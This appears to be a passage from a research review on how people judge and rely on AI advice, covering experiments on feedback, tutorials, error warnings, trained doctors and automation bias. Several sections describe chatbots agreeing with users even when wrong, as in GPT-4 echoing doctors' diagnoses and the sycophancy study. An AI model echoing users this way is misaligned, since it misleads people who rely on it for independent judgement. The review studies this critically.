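This method works if people's confident answers are usually right. The table shows how often a person would agree with a weak AI and a strong one on yes-or-no questions if the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

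| Accuracy of the person's confident answers | Agreement with an AI that is 60% accurate | Agreement with an AI that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 42% |

An expert can easily tell a stronger AI from a weaker one by how often each agrees with the expert's own confident answers. Someone whose confident answers are no better than guesses learns nothing from this comparison, and someone whose confident answers are more often wrong than right will think the weaker AI is better. The people who most need a good AI's help are therefore the least able to recognise one this way.

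An AI will also seem more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as its user, because the two will agree more often. A chatbot that repeats the user's opinion, as GPT-4 often did with doctors' diagnoses, could seem excellent without giving the user any new information.

The results of a later experiment by He and colleagues fit this account. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on eight out of ten reviews. They were not told its accuracy, and estimated that it was right on about 5.8 out of ten. Their average rates of agreement and switching suggest that their first answers matched the AI's only about half the time, so they may have taken disagreement as a sign that the AI was wrong.

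The most accurate quarter of participants put the AI's score at 6.9 out of ten, and the least accurate quarter put it at 4.7. As in the logic experiment, however, participants had the AI's help when answering, so underrating the AI may have led to low accuracy rather than resulted from it.

### First impressions and the debugging experiment

The order in which people see an AI's successes and errors may also matter. He and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues, among others, as evidence that a bad first impression can lead people to underestimate an AI and rely on it less. Nourani and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the early cases.

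If people get feedback on an AI only when they use it, early errors could have a lasting effect even without anchoring. An AI that is 90% accurate has a 41% chance of making at least one error in its first five answers. Someone who stops using it after an early error will not see its later successes, while someone who first sees five right answers will probably keep using it and eventually discover its errors. People are therefore more likely to correct a good first impression than a bad one.

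He and colleagues tested order and a more active kind of feedback in the hotel-review experiment. The 234 participants judged two batches of ten reviews in the two-stage procedure. For each verdict, the AI highlighted ten words that had influenced it.

Between the batches, 177 of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected misleading highlights and judged whether the AI's verdict was right, then learned the answer and saw which highlights they had missed. The AI was right on four of the eight. One group saw the right verdicts first, another saw the wrong ones first, and a third saw them in random order. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews as normal cases without feedback.

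The researchers expected debugging to make people better judges of the AI. Instead, these were the results for the people who did it:

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Switch fraction | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| RAIR (accepting right advice) | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RSR (rejecting wrong advice) | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Before debugging, participants accepted 38% of the right advice that contradicted them and about 36% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Afterwards, they accepted less of the right advice and slightly more of the wrong advice. Each batch had only two wrong verdicts, so the figures for wrong advice are imprecise, but there is no sign that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. They also still estimated the AI's accuracy at about six out of ten.

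He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it. In the group that saw the wrong verdicts first, RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29. But the changes did not differ significantly across the four groups, including the one that never debugged. The experiment therefore does not show that the order mattered, or even that debugging reduced reliance. Tiredness could also explain the decline, since participants took 51 minutes on average and the researchers had expected 30.

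The selection of cases was also a problem, as in the logic tutorial. The AI was wrong on a fifth of the ordinary reviews but half of the debugging reviews. Such a selection gives people more errors to learn from, but they need to know that the AI is usually wrong less often.

### Choosing among ten AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave people far more practice. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and then learned whether the answer was right. They did not see an AI's answer before handing over a decision, so the experiment tested their choice of system rather than their judgement of its advice.

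Good systems were right 90% of the time. The paper describes the bad systems inconsistently, but its payment calculations assume they were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Each group's number stayed the same, but a new set of systems appeared for every decision, so participants could learn how common bad systems were but not which ones to avoid.

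Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. All good systems and a third of the bad ones had a high-accuracy label, so a low-accuracy label always meant a bad system. The table shows the expected accuracy of handing over a decision, calculated from these figures, and how often participants handed one over, with both groups combined.

| Bad systems | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a system with a high label | Decisions handed over |
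|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed people would be about 55% accurate on their own. At that level, participants should have handed over every decision when three systems were bad and none when nine were bad. They adjusted in the right direction but much too little, and people without labels learned little over the 30 decisions. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

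A lack of evidence cannot fully explain this. With nine bad systems, a person who handed over ten decisions to randomly chosen systems would have had about a 95% chance of seeing fewer than half turn out right. But people who made most decisions themselves would have learned much less about the systems, because the feedback on those decisions covered only their own answers.

Labels showing each system's accuracy did not change how often people handed over decisions, but they helped people choose better systems. With three bad systems, people with labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people without them. With six, they got about 0.8 more, and with nine, the gain was small and not significant. People thus learned something from the labels that they had not worked out from experience.

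Another 30 people faced nine bad systems but also saw a data-quality label that let them identify the good system with certainty. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust may explain this, but the experiment did not test for them. Self-rated AI literacy did not predict how often participants used the systems, although people who rated theirs higher earned more.

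Feedback may help more when people can examine the advice and work out why it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, feedback and payment together did improve discrimination. Participants in that experiment, unlike Erlei's, could read the chatbot's answer and check it against the puzzle.

### What a few cases can show

Even someone who interprets feedback perfectly can learn little about an AI's accuracy from a few cases. Suppose an AI gets two of four questions right, as in the logic tutorial. The natural estimate of its accuracy is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. An AI with 7% accuracy would get two or more right about 2.5% of the time, and one with 93% accuracy would get two or fewer right equally often.

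More cases narrow the range slowly:

| Right answers | 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |

A perfect record can also be misleading. An AI with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no errors in 20 cases. The chance is 12% at 90% accuracy and 82% at 99%. A user who has seen 20 right answers in a row can rule out an error rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, but cannot tell whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in a thousand.

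Learning where an AI fails takes even longer. The gardener needs to see several wrong answers about seedlings before noticing a pattern. On average, a user will see five errors in 25 cases if an AI is wrong 20% of the time, but will need about 500 cases to see five if it is wrong 1% of the time. Those five errors may also have nothing in common. So as an AI improves, people learn less from experience about its remaining errors.

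### Rare errors and the habit of checking

Rare errors also make checking less rewarding. If checking an answer takes two minutes and catches half of the errors, a person spends 20 minutes checking for each error they catch when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and almost seven hours when it is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who stops checking when errors are this rare may be using their time sensibly.

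The final work can still get worse when an AI improves, if people check its output less. Suppose an AI translates 90% of sentences correctly, and a translator who checks them all catches 80% of the errors, which leaves 2% of the sentences wrong. If the AI improves to 97% and the translator stops checking, 3% are wrong, even though the AI makes less than a third as many mistakes.

Current models make this problem more pressing. In 2026, models such as GPT-5.5 could often answer the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues chose to make their own model fail. People who ask such models ordinary questions may see a long run of right answers before they notice an error.

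Laboratory experiments are poorly suited to studying how people rely on an AI that is rarely wrong. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, 100 participants with 40 cases each will see only 40 wrong answers in total, so researchers usually make errors much more common. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, so the participants who improved with feedback and payment were often reminded that it could fail. Their improvement might not carry over to a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

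The face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, also from 2026, comes closer, because its AI was wrong on only 7.5% of the pairs. Participants still rejected some of its correct advice, so they had not stopped judging for themselves. But an experiment with a few dozen decisions cannot show whether people keep checking after months of almost perfect advice.

Signal detection theory helps to explain why people who pay attention may still miss an AI's errors. If the AI gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a person with a d′ of 1, who can tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well, will make the fewest mistakes overall by rejecting only answers that look extremely doubtful. They will then catch less than 1% of the AI's errors. With a neutral threshold, they would catch 69% of the errors but also reject 31% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 35 of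 the 50 wrong ones and 293 of the 950 right ones. The neutral threshold is the best choice only if accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be if the error is a missed cancer and a false alarm leads to another scan.

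## Teaching people how AI systems fail

Teaching people where an AI fails can be much faster than letting them learn it from experience. The makers of the gardener's plant app, for example, could tell users in one sentence that it fails on seedlings.

That sentence would help because the gardener can see which plants are seedlings. A general warning that the app sometimes makes mistakes might only raise the gardener's acceptance threshold. It can improve discrimination only if it makes people look more closely at cases they can judge for themselves.

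### Rules learned from a model

A model can find patterns that people miss, and researchers can try to teach people those patterns. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with fake hotel reviews. They trained a model on reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by guests and half by people paid to imagine a stay, and it classified 86% of new reviews correctly. One sign of a fake review that the model used was the word "Chicago", because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of the particular places a real guest would mention.

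Some tutorials listed rules based on such clues, for example that genuine reviews contain more details about space and size. Others had people judge ten reviews and then showed them the correct answer, the model's prediction and the words that had influenced it. In the first experiment, 400 people took one of five tutorials and 80 took none. Everyone then judged 20 reviews without help. People who took a tutorial judged about 60% of the reviews correctly. They did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant for only two of the five tutorials.

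In the second experiment, everyone had a tutorial, and some people also saw words in each review coloured to show whether they suggested it was genuine or fake. These people's accuracy rose to about 70%. Adding the model's verdict did not significantly improve accuracy further, even when people were told that the model was about 86% accurate, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. In the third experiment, all 480 participants saw highlighted words but no verdict, and those with a tutorial were significantly more accurate than those without.

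A tutorial of this kind can therefore improve people's own judgement a little. The experiments did not test whether it helps people decide when to overrule the model. The model also happened to be right about all ten tutorial reviews, so people never saw it fail. Someone who mastered all the model's rules would judge 86% of reviews correctly but would make the same errors as the model, and so would catch none of them.

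People need to know why a rule works to catch errors. In a small preliminary study, seven of the 12 students who saw example reviews memorised suspicious words, and all 12 were puzzled about why those words mattered. Someone who understands why "Chicago" is suspicious can see that the rule may fail for a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago. Lai and colleagues recommend tutorials that explain the reasons behind a model's clues and cover its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

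How useful people found a tutorial was a poor indicator of how much it helped them. Ninety percent of those whose tutorial had both the rules and the examples found it useful, the highest share for any version, but they were no more accurate than people who had the other tutorials.

### General facts about AI

A lesson can also cover AI in general. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which would mean that people got better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Puppart and Aru therefore had reason to expect their own text to help, but it did not stop school students from accepting ChatGPT's wrong answers.

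Puppart and Aru studied 36 students in their final year at Estonian schools. All read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The 19 students in the intervention group also read about how it predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt and where it fails. The text included examples, such as an answer that described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler, and a warning that ChatGPT can get even simple mathematics and logic wrong. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text.

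They then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, and chose whether to use that answer. Four of the answers were wrong. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

| | Introduction only (17 students) | Full text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
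| c (threshold) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Students with the full text accepted slightly less of the wrong advice, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected nearly twice as much of the right advice, which was a significant difference (p = .025). On these averages, the text made students warier and halved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The sample is far too small to establish the fall in discrimination. The 17 students without the full text made only 68 decisions about right advice and 68 about wrong advice. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of about 0.3. The text may have reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Acceptance of wrong advice may well have fallen, so the study can't rule out that students simply became averse to ChatGPT.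 Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because aversion should have made students accept less wrong advice too.

The researchers also excluded five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds. They did not exclude fast readers from the other group, whose text was much shorter. This should have favoured the full text, because it removed the least careful readers from that group.

The content of the text may explain why it did not help. Its warning about mathematics applied equally to all eight puzzles, so it did not indicate which four answers were wrong. It advised students to reword their questions, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere, but they were working from screenshots, so they could not ask ChatGPT anything and needed to check the steps shown. In one puzzle, four girls are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, and two pairs of their ages must each add up to a multiple of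 five. ChatGPT's solution used an age that was not on the list and treated 26 and 22 as multiples of five. Spotting these errors takes only basic arithmetic, but 21 of the 36 students accepted the answer.

The procedure may also have exaggerated under-reliance. Students who rejected a recommendation had to choose from four other answers, which never included ChatGPT's. A student who wanted to solve the puzzle alone could therefore reach the same right answer as ChatGPT and be unable to give it. The full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking, so students who read it may have been more likely to try solving the puzzles alone.

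Rejecting right advice would matter more if the AI were right more often. In the experiment, half the advice was wrong. Students given only the introduction responded correctly to about 62.5% of recommendations, by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and those given the full text did so for about 57.2%. If ChatGPT had been right on 90% of the puzzles and students had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, these figures would have been 77% and 62%.

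### Reminders that AI can be wrong

A reminder can be as short as a sentence. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested reminders in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of cell samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 samples, most of them saw recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all of which had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

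In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read neither statement. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares samples on which the AI was wrong with samples that had the opposite mix of colours, on which it was right. The last column shows how often participants made the AI's mistake when working without it afterwards.

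| Experiment | Information about errors | Accepted wrong advice | Accepted right advice | Made the AI's mistake later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 95% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 93% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 94% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 94% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 97% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 95% | 15% |

In the second experiment, people with the warning accepted much less wrong advice and just as much right advice. Calculated from these rates, d′ was about 2.1 without the warning and 2.5 with it, which would mean the warning helped people tell right advice from wrong. But in the third experiment, which used the same warning, the difference in accepting wrong advice almost disappeared. Across both experiments, people accepted about 24% of the wrong advice with the warning and 32% without it, so the benefit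 is probably small.

The task was also easy enough that a reminder had a good chance of working. In the third experiment, another group that never had the AI's help misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, so nearly everyone could see the right answer if they looked. A reminder to look may be enough for such a task, but not for one that takes expert knowledge.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising an AI's error rate is better than emphasising its accuracy. However, the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy did not differ significantly, and the paper cites earlier experiments by Kim and Song that also found no difference. Both descriptions contain the same information, so a person who reasoned perfectly would respond to them in the same way.

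Knowing how often the AI was wrong was not enough to avoid its errors. At the end of the first experiment, participants who had read neither figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate. Their average estimate was 22%, and the true rate was about 17%. Yet they had accepted wrong advice most often. They could have done better by noticing that all the errors involved one mix of colours.

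Bad advice from an AI can keep causing mistakes after people stop using it. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning later misclassified 24% of the samples of the type it had got wrong, compared with 6% of people who had never used it. People who had used it with a warning misclassified 15%. Vicente and Matute interpret this as a protective effect because the rate was not significantly different from that of people who had never used the AI. But it was also not significantly different from the rate for people without the warning, so this comparison does not establish that the warning protected them.

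### Warnings about particular failures

A more specific warning can help people decide which answers to doubt. Models often do worse on data unlike their training data. For example, a model trained to price city flats may misjudge farmhouses. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin, *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), in which a short text about this problem significantly reduced over-reliance. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin then studied machine learning tutorials for people without technical training.

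Lower over-reliance alone does not show that a warning about unfamiliar data works as intended. If a pricing model was trained on city flats, people who understood the warning would become more sceptical of its prices for farmhouses but accept its prices for city flats as readily as before. They would also need to recognise unfamiliar cases, which is easy with a farmhouse but hard with, say, a scan from a different make of machine.

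Users can cause a chatbot to fail, because language models tend to agree with users even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people to guard against it. Their 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, worked on four imaginary survival problems. For each, they ranked a set of items, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking, which the researchers compared with an expert's.

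After working on two problems, all 60 participants watched a general video about AI, which mentioned AI's tendency to agree with users. Another video then taught 28 of them to write clear prompts. The other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask the model for criticism and request evidence. This training is meant to improve the advice people get rather than their judgement of it.

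Participants who began with better rankings got better advice. For each extra item a participant wrongly placed among the top six, the model's top six contained about 0.26 more wrong items on average. The model may have copied the participants' mistakes, or people and models may both tend to overrate some of the same useless items.

After the training on sycophancy changed how people asked, the model was less likely to place their wrong items at the same ranks, relative to the change in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it was no less likely to include those items somewhere in its top six, and participants' final rankings did not improve. Both groups had heard about the model's tendency to agree, so the experiment tested only whether the extra training helped, not whether the general video did.

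Other lessons try to discourage people from asking an AI certain questions. In a 2025 trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, about 600 Australian adults without a university education saw an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images on the same subject, or neither. They then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions. For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 3.12 out of five in the control group, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. The groups' ratings did not differ for less risky questions.

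This pattern is encouraging because people seem to have learned a useful distinction between the two kinds of question. A general dislike of ChatGPT would have made them less willing to ask either kind. However, the trial did not test whether anyone could recognise a wrong answer. It measured only intentions, and someone who plans to ask a doctor may still turn to a chatbot in the middle of the night. Both lessons also reduced people's trust in ChatGPT.

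### Practice in questioning a chatbot

People may know about a failure and still not look for it. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, therefore combined explanation with practice in a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed common faults in answers. Then, in small groups, they practised reading a task's goal and a suggested prompt, predicting whether the prompt would work, trying it and judging the answer. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

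Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others each used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts were underspecified, meaning that they left out information the chatbot needed. For a problem about why a lake freezes from the top down, for example, an underspecified prompt might be "Why does water freeze?"

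| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Based on these rates, pupils who had attended the workshop replaced the prompt or asked a follow-up question for about 79% of the underspecified prompts, compared with about 52% for other pupils. The workshop group's final scores were only slightly higher, because pupils still had to recognise a good answer and explain it in their own words.

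It is less clear that the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from bad. Pupils who took it accepted fewer of both kinds than those who didn't, though the difference for well-specified prompts was not significant. The average d′ for prompts was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference was not significant either (p = .150). This d′ also measures something different from the d′ for Puppart and Aru's students, who judged answers rather than prompts.

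Pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence that they could tell good answers from poor ones. Underspecified prompts usually produced poor answers, and prompt quality had a larger effect on whether pupils judged an answer to be correct among those who had attended the workshop (p = .012). The analysis covered only the prompts that pupils had accepted, so the two groups were not judging exactly the same answers.

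The workshop also seems to have reduced the harm done by rejecting a good prompt. Without it, pupils tended to get worse results when they replaced a well-specified prompt than when they accepted one, probably because they left out something important. The workshop group showed no such loss. Scepticism is useful only if people can find something better than what they reject, and practice may have helped the workshop group do this.

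The researchers assigned whole classes according to the school timetable rather than at random, and they did not measure pupils' ability in science beforehand. They also treated pupils as independent in their statistical tests, although classmates share teachers and lessons. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

Another 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent from the test, and a further 19 pupils did not finish. If the absent pupils were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, the workshop would look more effective than it was. They would have had to average about 7.2 out of 20 to cancel the gap in final scores, far below their classmates' 11.4. Their absence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but differences between the classes could.

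The workshop had better results than the text Puppart and Aru tested, but this doesn't prove that practice works better than reading. The workshop took two hours and the text only four minutes, and the workshop's pupils could question a live chatbot. They could also see what was missing from each prompt by comparing it with the problem on paper, whereas a wrong step in a mathematical solution may be harder to find.

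### Whether lessons last and transfer

The effect of a lesson has to last beyond the day people receive it. Clerc and colleagues tested people two days after the lesson, but Puppart and Aru, Vicente and Matute, and Koyuturk and colleagues tested them in the same session. Caution can fade even within a session. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people accepted more wrong advice in the second half of the trials with the AI than in the first, whether or not they had read the warning.

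There is some evidence that a practised routine transfers to new tasks, since the pupils in France used it on science problems unlike those in the workshop. Vicente and Matute found no sign that their warnings transferred. After removing the AI, they included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people classified these samples in line with the AI's earlier mistakes 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it, but the difference was not significant.

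Specific lessons are more useful for the cases they describe, but they cover fewer cases and can go out of date. Suppose a chatbot answers 50% of tax questions correctly and an accountant answers 70% correctly. If the accountant would otherwise always follow the chatbot, a warning to ignore it on tax raises their accuracy from 50% to 70%. If a new version of the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the same warning lowers their accuracy from 95% to 70%. Companies update chatbots often, so anyone who teaches a list of failures has to keep testing whether they still occur.

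A routine for checking answers depends less on the version of the model than knowledge of specific failures does. Comparing an answer with the question, or a total with the figures it came from, can reveal many kinds of errors. But people may stop checking when errors are rare, even if they learned the routine well.

Researchers could test which content works by randomly assigning people to lessons of the same length that teach general facts, warn about a particular failure, or give practice in checking. Everyone would then answer the same questions in a two-stage procedure, with both right and wrong advice, soon after the lesson and again weeks later. Including questions to which the warning does not apply would show whether people had become more selective or just more suspicious. Longer teaching may also be necessary, and some trials have given doctors 20-hour courses.

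## Trained doctors and cues shown with the advice

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at LUMS, a university in Lahore, ran three randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on language models. In the first two trials, the course lasted 20 hours and covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

### Access to a model after training

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). All could use their usual medical resources, and half could also use GPT-4o. Experts scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

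Of the 60 doctors, 58 finished. Those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the doctors achieved augmentation but not complementary performance. They made about 70% of the gain they would have made by submitting the model's answers. Yet LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved contextual factors and red flags (signs of possible serious illness, such as unexplained weight loss in someone with back pain) that the model seems to have missed. Some of the 31% may be due to chance, because scores vary from case to case, but doctors who could recognise such cases in advance could beat the model.

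It is unclear how much of the doctors' large gain came from the training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a similar task without teaching them to write prompts. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But doctors without a model scored only 42.6% in Pakistan, so the doctors there had much more to gain. The trials also used different models and different doctors.

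All the doctors in the Pakistan trial received the training, including those who could not use the model. The trial therefore estimates how access to a model affects trained doctors, but not what the training added. Measuring the effect of training would take four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with and without the model. If the model helped trained doctors by 27 points and untrained doctors by 20, the training would have added seven points to the model's benefit. The trial's abstract concludes that AI education is critically needed, but the results are equally compatible with the training having made no difference.

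### Wrong recommendations in half the cases

In the second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 trained doctors assessed six vignettes in the summer of 2025. All could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

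| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), or 23 points lower than doctors with good advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice had no effect on the rest, it lowered the scores of doctors who consulted ChatGPT by about 33 points on those three cases.

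The abstract attributes the loss to automation bias. But doctors given a wrong recommendation also lacked the help of a correct one, so they would score lower than colleagues with good advice even if they ignored the error completely. The trial had no group of doctors working without advice, so its results cannot separate lost help from harmful deference. The table shows how the 23 points would divide under three assumptions.

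| Assumed score without advice | Lost help | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 62% | 23 points | none |
| 43%, as in the first trial | 42 points | none (a gain of 19 points) |

Doctors earned marks for useful evidence and sensible tests, which a recommendation can list even when its diagnosis is wrong. This may partly explain the odd result in the last row. The vignettes may also have been easier than those in the first trial. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors do much worse when a model's advice is wrong than when it is right, but not whether they would have done better without the model. It also can't show whether the course protected them, because untrained doctors might have lost more, less or the same.

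The earlier study of radiologists given wrong suggestions cannot settle the question, because it had no group without advice either.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether information shown beside the advice could reduce automation bias. They gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six vignettes. All the doctors received three recommendations with deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light with a percentage, based on how three language models rated that recommendation.

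According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial, the three models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if their average confidence in the recommendation is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that figure but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, an average confidence of 70% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

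Doctors shown the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) in a trial where half of the recommendations were wrong. This gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations, and the benefit in practice depends on how much the cues changed scores for each. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. With a model that is wrong in one case out of ten, they would then raise the average score by 1.5 points. But if the cues lowered scores by five points when the advice was right, they must have raised them by about 20 when it was wrong, and with the same model they would lower the average score by 2.5 points.

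The doctors may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of the recommendation. If the lights were accurate, a doctor could do well by accepting every recommendation with a green or orange light and rejecting every one with a red light, without examining any advice more carefully. That could still be good for patients, but the lights may be less accurate outside the trial, where the three models would have to catch ChatGPT's own mistakes instead of errors inserted by researchers. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, GPT-5.1 may well make the same one when it rates the answer, and the other two models may too. Because doctors saw both cues together, we can't tell from the trial whether the reminder about general accuracy contributed anything.

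### Comparing the AI with the person

A red light does not indicate whether the doctor is likely to do better than the recommendation. In the example, a recommendation with an average rating of 85% gets a red light, but a doctor who is right in only 60% of such cases should usually follow it.

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a system that estimates how likely the participant and the AI each are to be right on each question. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as education and occupation. Each participant first made 20 predictions alone. The system inferred rules from these answers, for example that people without a degree earn less than $50,000, and the participant corrected any rules that seemed wrong. For each new question, the system applied the participant's rules to similar people whose incomes were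 known. If the rules gave the right answer for most of them, it estimated that the participant would probably be right.

The 289 participants included in the analysis then made 20 more predictions. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's advice along with its confidence. The other three groups used the estimates in different ways. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
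|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with both estimates | 75.8% |
| Advice only after their own answer, if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| No advice, if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three groups that used the estimates did better than people alone or the AI alone, which is rare in this research. The improvement over showing the AI's confidence was less than one question in 20, and was statistically significant only for the group that sometimes had to answer first (p = .027). All three groups agreed less often with wrong advice, although the difference was not quite significant for the group that simply saw both estimates. Their agreement with right advice did not change significantly. However, when the system rated the participant above the AI but the AI was right, people who could not see the advice were less accurate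 than those in the other two groups.

Participants found the system more complex when it showed both estimates or sometimes made them answer first. Of the 59 people who saw both estimates, 19 said they went with whichever was higher, and 15 said they ignored them. Some doubted that a computer could judge their ability. To use the method, each user first has to answer practice questions and check the rules, and the system needs a large set of similar cases with known answers. A hospital might have such records for common illnesses but not for rare ones.

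### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested procedures that don't require estimating anyone's ability. They call these "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for measures that interrupt a quick judgement, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

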